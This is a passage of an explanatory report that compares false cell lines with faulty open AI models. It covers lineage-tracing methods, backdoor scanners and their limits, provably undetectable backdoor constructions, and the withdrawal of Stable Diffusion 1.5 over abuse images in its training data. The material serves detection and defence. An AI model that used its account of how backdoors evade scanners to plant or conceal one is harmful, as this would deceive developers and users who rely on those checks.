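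Ogawa and colleagues' own method, TRACE, infers the order from the data used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability that a model gives to that task's examples, and the model's descendants keep much of the increase. Let S_m be the average log-probability per token that model m gives to the correct answers for a task. The gain from model f to model m on that task is

δ(f → m) = S_m − S_f,

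averaged over the examples. If f is m's parent, there should be a clear gain on one task, the one that the developer used to turn f into m, and almost no change on the others. The researchers turn this into a score for each possible parent:

score(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest gains and δ_min is the lowest value.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to get model A, then fine-tunes A on translation to get B. Someone else fine-tunes the same base model on summaries to get C. The scores below for B's possible parents are invented but plausible.

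| Possible parent of B | Gain on mathematics | Gain on translation | Gain on summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Base model | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |

A has the highest score, as it should. If B were the parent of A, the only change would be a loss of 0.6 on translation, so the score would be −0.6. An algorithm then picks the family tree with the highest total score.

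The researchers tested two versions on 25 family trees of seven or nine models each, which they had built from two Llama models and one Qwen model. TRACE-Edge is the version in the example. TRACE-Set first lists the tasks that each model seems to have learned, then looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter. The table gives the share of models whose parent each method identified. "Similar examples" come from the same kind of data but were not used in training.

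| Method | With the training examples | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |
| Similarity of answers, given the base model | 62% | 51% |
| Naming the base model as every parent | 32% | 32% |

The method works fairly well for a company that gave a contractor its data and wants to check what it got back. An outsider who has only similar examples identifies little more than half the parents correctly. With such examples, TRACE-Edge found only 23% of the parents in the trees made from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fewer than it would have found by naming the base model every time. The trace of an ancestor's task fades first. The researchers detected it in 92% of cases with the original examples but in only 46% with similar ones. Without that trace, a parent can be hard to tell from a sibling.

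These results also depend on generous assumptions. The researchers knew the base model and every task, and the tree had no missing or merged models. TRACE reconstructs a tree instead of testing whether two models are related, so it has no null hypothesis and names a parent for every model, even if the true parent isn't among the candidates. In a case like SPC-A1, where the laboratory found no match, TRACE would have named the closest candidate as the parent.

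Having the weights helps, but doesn't by itself show which model came first. Ogawa and colleagues linked models by the distance between their weights and recovered every parent–child link in their trees, but not which model in each pair was the parent. Another method, MoTHer, infers this from how the values of the weights are distributed.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider a publisher who lies about the order. Someone might take a model's grandparent and present it as the parent to gain credit for the descendant. Their check uses the weights of the claimed parent, θ_P, the child, θ_C, and the parent's own starting point, θ₀, to build a third model:

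θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

This third model is meant to contain what the child lost or changed. If the claim is true, the parent's responses to a set of test inputs, expressed as lists of numbers, should roughly equal the child's plus the third model's. The researchers argue that every true parent and child must meet this condition, so failing it counts against a claim, but passing it does not logically prove the claim. The check also needs the parent's starting weights, which outside users will rarely have.

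### Students, missing parents and defects

None of the weight tests can link a distilled student to its teacher if the student started from other weights. Zhu and colleagues define such a pair as independent, so a large p-value would be the correct result. Olmo 3 would test as unrelated to Qwen3 32B, although Qwen3 32B wrote some of Olmo 3's training answers. Comparing the models' answers might work better, because a student can learn its teacher's unusual mistakes. But a match would not show whether the student learned them from the teacher or both models learned them from the same web pages.

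References are easier to find for open models than for old cell lines. A base model's published weights are an exact reference as long as someone keeps the file, whereas the original donor's tissue is usually gone. If the parent model is private or withdrawn, though, the auditor is in the same position as the editors who first looked up SPC-A1. A model that matches nothing on record may be original, or its parent may be missing from the record.

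Even a conclusive test of descent reveals little about a model's defects. If a test proves that a company's model descends from a base with a known backdoor, the company learns where a backdoor could have come from, but not whether its model has one. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor from each of Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, but they would all still count as descendants of their poisoned parents. Proof of descent from a clean base doesn't guarantee that a model is clean either, because a later developer may have added a defect.

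## Can the defect itself be found in a model?

Researchers can now find most of the backdoors they plant in open models as a test. But each method is designed to find particular kinds of backdoor, and none can show that a model has no backdoor. Testing cell lines for mycoplasma is easier because biologists know what they are looking for.

### A contaminant with known DNA

An STR profile covers only human DNA, so laboratories test for mycoplasma separately. They either apply a fluorescent stain that makes DNA visible or use PCR, which STR tests also use, to target mycoplasma DNA.

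Olarerin-George and Hogenesch (2015), in *Assessing the prevalence of mycoplasma contamination in cell culture*, estimated how common the infection is by searching data that other laboratories had published. They took 9,395 RNA-sequencing samples from 884 projects and compared up to a million sequences from each sample with the genomes of four common mycoplasmas. They counted a project as contaminated if at least one sample had 100 or more mycoplasma sequences per million. Of the 484 projects with cultured cells, 52 (11%) were contaminated, and none of the 344 projects with uncultured samples were. Trastulla, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2022), in *Computational estimation of quality and clinical relevance of cancer cell lines*, cite this result as 11% of the 9,395 samples, but it is 11% of the 484 projects with cultured cells.

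The true rate is probably higher, since a threshold of 10 sequences per million gave about 15% and separated cultured from uncultured samples just as well. Of the 20 most contaminated projects, 18 led to published papers, some of them in *Nature* and *Cell*. *Mycoplasma contamination in the 1000 Genomes Project* reports that some mycoplasma genes have entered international databases as human genes.

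Olarerin-George and Hogenesch could search old data from hundreds of laboratories because they had the mycoplasma genomes. A developer looking for a backdoor has no such reference, because the attacker chooses the trigger. According to *Lethe* (2025), the trigger can be a single word, a topic, a sentence structure, or several strings that must all appear. Mycoplasma DNA is also separate from the cell's own DNA, whereas a backdoor is in the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work.

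### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

A benchmark score is an average over test questions. If a share f of the questions contains the trigger, the score is

score = (1 − f) × A_clean + f × A_triggered,

where A_clean and A_triggered are the model's accuracy without and with the trigger. Test sets almost never contain an attacker's trigger, so f is zero and the second term disappears. Even if one question in 10,000 contained it and the model got all of those wrong, a score of 92% would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points.

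In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in BERT, a small language model, and fine-tuned it to judge whether film reviews were positive. The backdoored model scored 92.09%, compared with 92.66% for a clean model, but the attack succeeded 100% of the time. On a test of offensive language, the backdoored model scored slightly higher than the clean one.

A practical scanner has to narrow its search for triggers, because guessing them at random would take too long. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible sequences of five tokens, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about a million years.

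### Making a model leak its trigger

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft described a scanner that gets a model to reproduce the data that poisoned it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with a backdoor often memorise the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message and records what the model writes next, using 510 different settings.
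2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and gives each piece a score.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so its attention weights, which measure how much it uses one token when processing another, are low between the two. The model's usual answer also becomes unlikely, and its output becomes more predictable. The scanner measures predictability by the entropy of the next token,

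H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible token. If a model gives four tokens 25% each, H is 1.39. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves the others at 1%, H falls to 0.17.

The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters:

| Backdoor | Models tested | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Writes insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
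| None | 13 | 0 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner can search for candidate triggers without being given the trigger or the hidden behaviour. But its last step measured one of the two behaviours by how alike the answers became and the other by how many security flaws the code contained. A developer might have to add another measure to catch, for example, a backdoor that leaks passwords. In three of the five missed cases in the first row, the scanner's best candidate was part of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger, so a person reading the results might still have become suspicious.

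The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because incomplete versions often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

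Microsoft also says in its announcement that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss some other kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test whether the scanner still works after someone fine-tunes a poisoned model on clean data. The memorised examples might fade before the backdoor does, so these detection rates may not hold for derivatives.

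### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

A method that doesn't depend on memorised examples compares the suspect's activations with those of a model assumed to be clean. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tuned the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then gave both models other prompts and measured the remaining difference,

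s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(x) − h′_l(x)‖,

where h_l(x) and h′_l(x) are the two models' activations at layer l for the prompt x. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual with that prompt.

They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this kind of difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. For a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter, one version of the measure scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by one literal string, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. People can write prompts that resemble an obsession with Harry Potter, but few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary string.

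The method produces a list for a person to read, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate to compare with Microsoft's. It also needs some test prompts close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of such prompts because they expected any large collection to contain them. A developer who compares a derivative with its own base could miss an inherited backdoor, because both models may contain it. The method also allows comparison with a clean model from another family, which makes a miss of this kind less likely.

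Internal signals of a backdoor are much easier to find when a researcher already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes features inside two models that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching it off might not disable the backdoor.

### Searching a pretrained model for planted words

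Patronus, a method from Zhao and colleagues, looks for backdoors that an attacker puts in a pretrained model so that they work after fine-tuning on many different tasks. These backdoors give every sentence that contains the trigger nearly the same internal representation. The table gives the cosine similarity between representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

| Sentences compared | Clean BERT | Poisoned BERT |
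|---|---|---|
| Two different sentences, both with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Sentences with and without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |

The search starts with several random words and repeatedly replaces them with words that make this pattern stronger. To avoid running the model on every possible word, it estimates the effect of each replacement:

change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L,

where e_new and e_old are the lists of numbers the model uses to represent the two words, and ∇L shows how the search loss changes with those numbers. A lower loss means a stronger pattern.

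Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 poisoned models and flagged none of 15 clean ones. But after five rounds of searching, it had recovered only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers. This took 15 to 32 hours for 30 models.

The results come mostly from BERT and similar small models that classify text. The tests also included a text-generating model with 1.3 billion parameters, but only on classification tasks. The search for whole words used a dictionary of 7,000, so it would miss a trigger that was a topic or a rare name outside the dictionary. Patronus still helps with inherited defects, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not the trigger words the attacker chose. Once a developer has found a trigger in a base model, anyone can try it on the derivatives.

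### Finding a teacher's trait in weight updates

Subliminal traits need a different search method, because there may be no trigger and the training data may look harmless. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* introduces a method called STIFLE. The teacher writes datasets for different tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each one, then compare what the copies learn. The trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the changes from learning each task should vary.

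Let Δ̄ be the average change in the weights and S the matrix that records how the changes vary between datasets. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Suppose four datasets change a model along two directions, one for the trait and one for a skill:

| Dataset | Trait | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Mean | 1 | 4 |
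| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill. The two columns are uncorrelated here, so applying S⁻¹ divides each mean by its variance. This gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

The estimate is provably close to the trait if the trait is much more consistent across datasets than any skill and its strength is unrelated to the skills each dataset uses. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers estimated the direction from nine tasks and used it to change a model trained on a tenth task. Removing the direction suppressed the teacher's favourite animal with little effect on the task. Strengthening it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a tester could discover the trait without knowing what to look for.

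STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no trait, and a person has to work out what the direction means. STIFLE therefore has no detection or false-alarm rate. The tests covered only animal preferences in one model with low-rank adapters. They don't show whether the method works for backdoors, which may not affect every dataset in the same way.

### Removing backdoors that nobody has found

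Removing one known backdoor can weaken others that the defender doesn't know about. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, change its tone, write only in capital or lowercase letters, or repeat one of two fixed sentences.

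To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the trigger but kept the normal continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing either of the letter-case backdoors had the same effect. Training for 20 steps on clean text alone did not weaken the backdoors.

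The two fixed-sentence backdoors were much harder to suppress this way, and still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. In another model family, removing the lowercase backdoor weakened language-switching backdoors that the model had acquired earlier, in pretraining.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant a backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues the same idea. But Bouger and colleagues' triggers all had the same form, so the models may have learned only to ignore strings of three odd words. Trigger type also mattered in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't be sure of planting the right type, and has no direct way to check whether the attacker's backdoor is gone.

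### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to build them.

The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a check to the model that changes the output if one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from the clean model. The construction works for any model, provided that secure signatures exist, but it doesn't hide the check from someone who can inspect the model's internals.

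The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm but secretly replaces its random numbers with specially chosen ones. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. The proof applies to simple networks whose first layer stays random while training adjusts the rest, so it doesn't cover language models.

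In both constructions, the attacker controls how the model is made. The proofs don't show that someone who can only put poisoned pages on the web could create such a backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner finds many backdoors that come from poisoned data. But if the assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can detect every backdoor, so passing a scan can't prove that a model is clean.

### Why most alarms would be false

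Suppose someone scans 150,000 derivatives, about as many as Qwen had on Hugging Face in August 2026, and 0.1% of them are defective. Suppose also that the scanner detects 90% of defective models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These rates are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a whole repository.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 defective models | 135 | 15 |
| 149,850 clean models | About 1,500 | About 148,350 |

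Only about 8% of the alarms would be correct. Rescanning the flagged models with a second scanner that had the same error rates would leave about 122 defective models and 15 clean ones, but only if the two scanners made their mistakes independently. Scanners that look for the same signs would often make the same mistakes. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic on current evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models with no false alarms, but the two studies above tested 13 and 15.

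Testing base models first takes much less time than starting with their derivatives. At an hour per scan, roughly the slowest speed in Zhao and colleagues' main tests, one machine could check Alibaba's 460 or so Qwen models in 19 days, whereas 150,000 derivatives would take 17 years. Larger models would take longer to scan, but the ratio between the two times would be similar. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about five false alarms among the 460, few enough for people to investigate each one.

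A scan of the base model misses defects that later developers add, so fine-tunes with many descendants, like the two in IBM's family tree, are worth scanning too. The scan could also miss defects that appear mainly after further training, as in the models of Gloaguen and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues.

If the scan finds a backdoor in the base model, it doesn't show which derivatives have kept it. But if it also recovers the trigger, developers can test each derivative with a few prompts containing that trigger, which takes far less work than a full scan. They should look for any unusual change in the answers, because later training may have changed what the trigger does.

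## What happens after a cell line or a base model is exposed as faulty?

Exposing a fault rarely stops people from using the faulty material. Biologists were still submitting papers on some false cell lines half a century after a colleague had shown what the cells were. The company that published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 withdrew it in August 2024, but one unofficial copy still had about 1.5 million downloads a month in March 2026.

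### Papers on lines already known to be false

After Gartler's survey, Walter Nelson-Rees brought HeLa contamination to wide attention. In 1974 he and his colleagues showed in *Science* that staining abnormal chromosomes to bring out their bands could reveal that one human line had contaminated another. They named more false lines in 1976 and published a major list in 1981. *The ghosts of HeLa* (Horbach and Halffman, 2017) describes the attempts to stop misidentification as often contentious. The subtitle of Michael Gold's 1986 book on the affair, *A Conspiracy of Cells*, called it a medical scandal.

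By 1981, Horbach and Halffman argue, most scientists who regularly used cell cultures could be expected to know of the problem. To see what they did with that knowledge, the two searched Web of Science, a database of scientific papers, for work on 451 lines. These were all the lines on ICLAC's Register in December 2016 that had no known authentic stock. They searched in two ways:

- For 255 of the lines, they found the paper that had announced the line, then collected every paper that cited it. Such papers usually do little except announce the line, so most scientists who cite one have used the cells.
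- For all the lines, they looked for the name in titles, abstracts and keywords, together with the word "cell", in 25 fields of research.

The searches found 32,755 papers, 57% of them published since 2000. The papers had more than 500,000 citations, excluding self-citations. More than a third came from the United States, so the problem was not confined to countries new to this research.

In random samples of these papers, 6.5% had not used a false line under its false name and so don't belong in the count. Horbach and Halffman put the maximum at 10%, which would leave about 29,500 papers. But they also missed many papers, because they dropped 15 names that were too ambiguous to search for and used only one spelling of each of the others. Souren and colleagues add that authors rarely name their cell lines in the parts of a paper that a database can search, so the true number is probably well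 above 32,755.

The total doesn't show how many scientists ignored a warning, because many of the papers came out before anyone had exposed the line. The rise since 2000 is also hard to interpret, since biologists now publish more papers of every kind. Three case studies are more informative. For these, Horbach and Halffman picked lines at random from the Register and read the later papers on them.

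| Cell line | Label | True identity | Exposed | Papers after exposure | Latest paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVA-31 | Prostate cancer | PC-3, another prostate cancer line | 2001 | 22 | 2016 |
| Four thymic lines | Thymus | Liver cancer | 1999 | 43 | 2016 |
| JCA-1 | Prostate cancer | Bladder cancer | 2001 | 18 | 2009 |

Of the 22 later papers that referred to ALVA-31, 20 used the line and only two mentioned the problem. In one, the researchers repeated the work in other prostate lines, including PC-3, to rule out that an effect was peculiar to ALVA-31. Because ALVA-31 cells are PC-3 cells, that part of the check compared the cells with themselves. Of the 15 most recent papers that cited the thymic lines, 13 used them as thymus cells without any warning, and the other two cited the original paper for its method.

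Scientists did stop using JCA-1, but not until eight years after it was exposed. Fourteen of the 18 papers published after the exposure simply reported using the line, mostly as prostate cancer cells, and three showed that their authors knew of the error. Horbach and Halffman don't establish why scientists stopped, and the reason may have had nothing to do with the exposure.

The error over HEp-2 has lasted much longer. Gartler showed in 1968 that these cells, supposedly from a cancer of the larynx, were HeLa. Souren and colleagues cite a search by Philippe Gorphe that found 1,036 papers published between 1954 and January 2018 that gave the cells the wrong origin. The number of papers using HEp-2 as larynx cancer cells had grown over the previous three decades. Souren and colleagues' journal was still receiving such manuscripts in 2022.

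### Money and patients

According to Souren and colleagues, Christopher Korch and Amanda Capes-Davis estimated that scientists had spent roughly $990 million to produce 9,894 papers using HEp-2 and Intestine 407, another HeLa line under a false name. This works out at almost exactly $100,000 a paper, so they probably multiplied the number of papers by an average cost. Some of the findings may still hold, so the money was not necessarily all wasted.

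False lines have also influenced the treatment of patients. Horbach and Halffman report that grants, patents and even drug trials have relied on misidentified cells. They cite a 2010 study by Boonstra and colleagues, which found that widely used lines of oesophageal adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the gullet, were misidentified. Patients in such a trial accept a drug's risks partly because of experiments on cells from a different cancer. The drug may still work, since one drug can work against several cancers, but the evidence for trying it on those patients is weaker than their doctors believe.

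### The defence that any cell will do

Gartler himself pointed out in 1968 that almost any human cell line would work for some experiments. Horbach and Halffman accept this and say that not all 32,755 papers contain serious errors. The saffron study in L02 cells, for example, may be sound apart from its conclusion about the liver.

They reply that readers can't tell which papers are sound. Someone who wants to cite a paper would have to look up every cell line in it and judge whether any misidentification changes the result. Few seem to take even the first step. Papers in fields such as psychiatry, engineering and agricultural science also cite work on misidentified lines, and readers in those fields have little training in judging cell experiments.

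The defence is correct about some papers, but it doesn't justify leaving them unlabelled. A notice that names the true cells does little harm to a sound paper and lets others reuse its data. Horbach and Halffman propose a short expression of concern beside each affected paper, stating what the cells really are and where to read more. They would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions are badly wrong and could mislead later research. Some scientists have more than a hundred affected papers, nearly always because of honest mistakes, and retracting them all would ruin careers and discourage others from reporting errors.

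### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes images from written descriptions. The American company Runway created it, using computing power that Stability AI paid for. Its training images came from LAION-5B, an index of 5.8 billion image links and captions that the nonprofit LAION had compiled from the web.

In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that the index contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The researchers compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, so they did not have to view the images themselves (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). Fortune (2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images. LAION (2024) cites 1,008 working links from the Stanford study and, after its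 own search, puts the upper limit at 2,236. On any of these counts, the images made up less than a millionth of the index.

The effect on the model is harder to measure. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn, a child-protection organisation, calls version 1.5 a uniquely high risk because its training data contained abuse images and also combined explicit images of adults with ordinary images of children. That combination could be enough to cause the fault on its own, as researchers had assumed before the Stanford report, so a model retrained without the illegal images might have kept much of the fault. Thorn also found that offenders mostly used derivatives of 1.5 trained further on explicit images of adults, so later training had made an inherited fault worse.

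Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a derivative of version 1.2, which was itself trained from version 1.1, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. Developers trained version 1.1 on the English part of LAION-5B, where LAION later found matches for hundreds of the suspect links. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 also descend from 1.2, so a full recall would have had to cover the whole series.

LAION took its index offline on the day of the Stanford report and asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. In August 2024 it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries. Anyone who still holds the old index can compare the two and delete every entry missing from the new one. The comparison doesn't reveal which of the removed links were illegal, because LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries. A model can't be cleaned this way, since what it learned from one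 image is spread across its weights.

The Stanford report recommended that developers retire models trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that it was downloaded more than six million times in its last month there, more than any other image generator on the site. The article's writers had been asking Hugging Face why it still hosted the model, and they believed their questions led to its removal.

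Runway gave a different reason for deleting the model on 29 August, calling it a "planned deprecation" of models and code that it no longer maintained (O'Brien, 2024, *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*). A developer who read that statement would have learned that 1.5 was old, but not that anything was wrong with it.

### What is still available in 2026

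A community account had put Stable Diffusion 1.5 back on Hugging Face by 7 September 2024, nine days after Runway deleted it. The account's page, *SD v1.5*, describes its contents as legacy models. Hugging Face's later list, *Image Generation*, gives the most recent figure for that copy.

| Date | Copy of version 1.5 | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Runway's original | Over 6 million |
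| December 2024 | Community copy | 3.31 million |
| November 2025 | Community copy | 2.36 million |
| March 2026 | Community copy | 1.51 million |

The withdrawal may have caused part of this decline, but four-year-old image generators tend to lose users anyway. Hugging Face also counts file requests rather than people, and one automated system can make thousands of requests, as Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*.

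A second copy had 163,000 downloads in March 2026, and an adapter made for version 1.5 had 46,500. Version 1.4, which nobody withdrew, was downloaded 449,000 times in July, according to Hugging Face's *sd*. In 2024, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, was hosting version 1.5 and hundreds of derivatives. It told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

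Stability AI had released a cleaner successor, version 2.0, in November 2022, after filtering adult content out of its training images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) tested how far people who make explicit images had adopted it by searching for three explicit terms. The search returned more than 179,000 results for the 1.x models and 128 for the 2.x models. These users found 2.0 unhelpful because it lacked the ability that made 1.x dangerous. The comparison with cell lines fails here, since no scientist prefers a cell line because its label is false.

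Newer models have since displaced 1.5 even among such users. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual images made of real people without their consent, found that SDXL, a later Stability AI model, was the most common base for the adapters these users shared, at 35.9%. SDXL had more than 300,000 results in the earlier search, so it could do what 2.0 could not. A replacement will draw users away from a faulty model only if it does what they want, and some users want the faulty behavior itself.

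### Why withdrawal does not reach the copies

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all its users at once. The hosting company DeepInfra did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to its page *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5*, it now sends customers' requests to another model because of low usage. The requests still work, and customers don't have to download anything. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by international experts, points out that a developer who has released a model's weights can't be sure that users will adopt a fix. The report calls the release of weights irreversible but adds that removing a model from the main sites hinders casual misuse.

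Publishers usually have no list of the people who downloaded a model. Runway's users learned of the withdrawal when their software failed to find the file. On Hugging Face's forum, the user aki0327 took the missing page for a licensing error and asked for access. Another user recommended the community copy because it had the same content. On the page of one derivative, muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted that the original was gone and told people to use something else, but gave no reason. Both replies solved the problem of the missing file, but neither user could tell from the empty page that there was another problem.

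Errors in parentage records make the copies harder to trace. A re-upload of the second copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, lists version 1.4 as its parent, although 1.5 came from 1.2. A warning sent to the declared descendants of 1.5 would miss this re-upload.

Copies can also change name or format. Hugging Face offers a version of the community copy that was converted for different software and named after the original research paper, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. The second copy comes as two files, one identical to Runway's and one stored at lower precision. A search for the hash of Runway's file would find the first but not the second.

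Some users preserve models because a site is about to remove them. When Civitai announced in 2025 that it would delete models of real people, 404 Media found hundreds of users organising to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face, some with software that moved them in batches. *From Celebrities to Anyone* studied a site that archives deleted models. Of the models that users shared through it, 63.0% had been deleted by at least one original host, and all of those were still available for download. The paper concludes that sites should try to stop harmful models before publication, because deleting them afterwards does so little.

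Most people who keep an old model have no such motive. Their software works and they see no reason to change it. More than 74% of downloads of Google's models are of old ones, mainly BERT from 2018, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*. If someone found a fault in a model that old, many of the people responsible for systems that use it might have changed jobs, and some might not know the model was there.

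### What a usable notice would need

A notice about a faulty model has to identify each affected file exactly, by its hash. It should also list related versions that may have the same fault, which for Stable Diffusion would mean the whole 1.x series. Converted and fine-tuned copies have different hashes, so the notice should explain how to test whether a model descends from the faulty one.

Developers of derivatives also need to know whether their own model is affected. For a backdoor, the notice could give the trigger, the hidden behaviour, and any evidence on whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, most developers could not lawfully test whether their derivative produces abuse images, so the notice should recommend a replacement and list what the replacement lacks, so that users with legitimate work can judge whether it meets their needs.

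The notice should stay at the model's old address, because software and people will keep looking there. Without one, readers may not learn of the defect. The August 2026 copy of the 1.5 model card states that Runway's version is deprecated and that the training data contains adult material, but it omits the abuse images, more than two and a half years after the Stanford report.

A hosting site could also attach the notice automatically to every declared descendant. Suppose each uploader names the parent with probability p, independently of the others. A notice that follows these links reaches a model n generations down only if every uploader in between has named a parent, so the share it reaches is

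pⁿ.

If 80% of uploaders name the parent model, the notice reaches 64% of grandchildren and 41% of the fourth generation. If 50% do, it reaches 25% of grandchildren and 6% of the fourth generation. The site could reach more derivatives by checking all its files for identical hashes and by testing models with no declared parent for descent from the faulty one, but neither method would reach copies on other sites or on private computers.

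LAION complains that it learned of the Stanford report from journalists a day before publication, although the researchers had known of the links for weeks or months. It argues that they should have warned it first, so that it could remove the index before others went looking for the links. An early private warning is even more important for a backdoor, because a public notice that includes the trigger also gives it to attackers. But a private warning can reach only developers who can be identified, and most developers using a popular base model will be unknown. The publisher will eventually have to either reveal the trigger to attackers or leave most developers unable to test for the backdoor.

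## Which authentication regimes worked for cells, and what would match them for models?

False cell lines became rarer where someone tested the cells, or checked proof of a test, before accepting them. Lists of false lines and warnings attached to their names probably helped too, but only against errors that were already known. None of this evidence comes from a randomised trial. Laboratories and journals chose their own rules, and the careful ones probably chose stricter rules, so some of the improvement may be due to their general care.

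Open models have a partial counterpart to each of these practices. The most mature counterparts verify where a file came from, but not whether the model has defects.

### Where laboratories got their cells

The German cell bank DSMZ keeps records of the lines that laboratories send it. *False and mycoplasma-contaminated leukemia-lymphoma cell lines* (Drexler, Dirks and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 848 lines that the bank received from 290 laboratories in 23 countries between 1990 and 2014. It put lines from their originators or reference cell banks in one group and lines that had passed through other laboratories in another.

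| Source of the line | False lines, 1990 to 2014 | Lines with mycoplasma, 1990 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Originator or reference bank | Fell from 15% to 6% | Fell from 23% to 0% |
| Another laboratory | 14% to 18% throughout | Fell from 48% to 21% |

A scientist who takes a line from a colleague therefore has about a one-in-six chance of getting false cells. If the errors are independent, a laboratory that collects four lines this way is slightly more likely than not to have at least one false line. At the 6% rate, the chance would be 22%.

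Infections became rarer in both groups, but false identities became rarer in only one, perhaps because laboratories test more readily for microbes than for identity. Ralston and Haskayne report that laboratories that skip identity tests often still check for infection. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cell banks' testing, because the better group also includes originators, who may have tested nothing.

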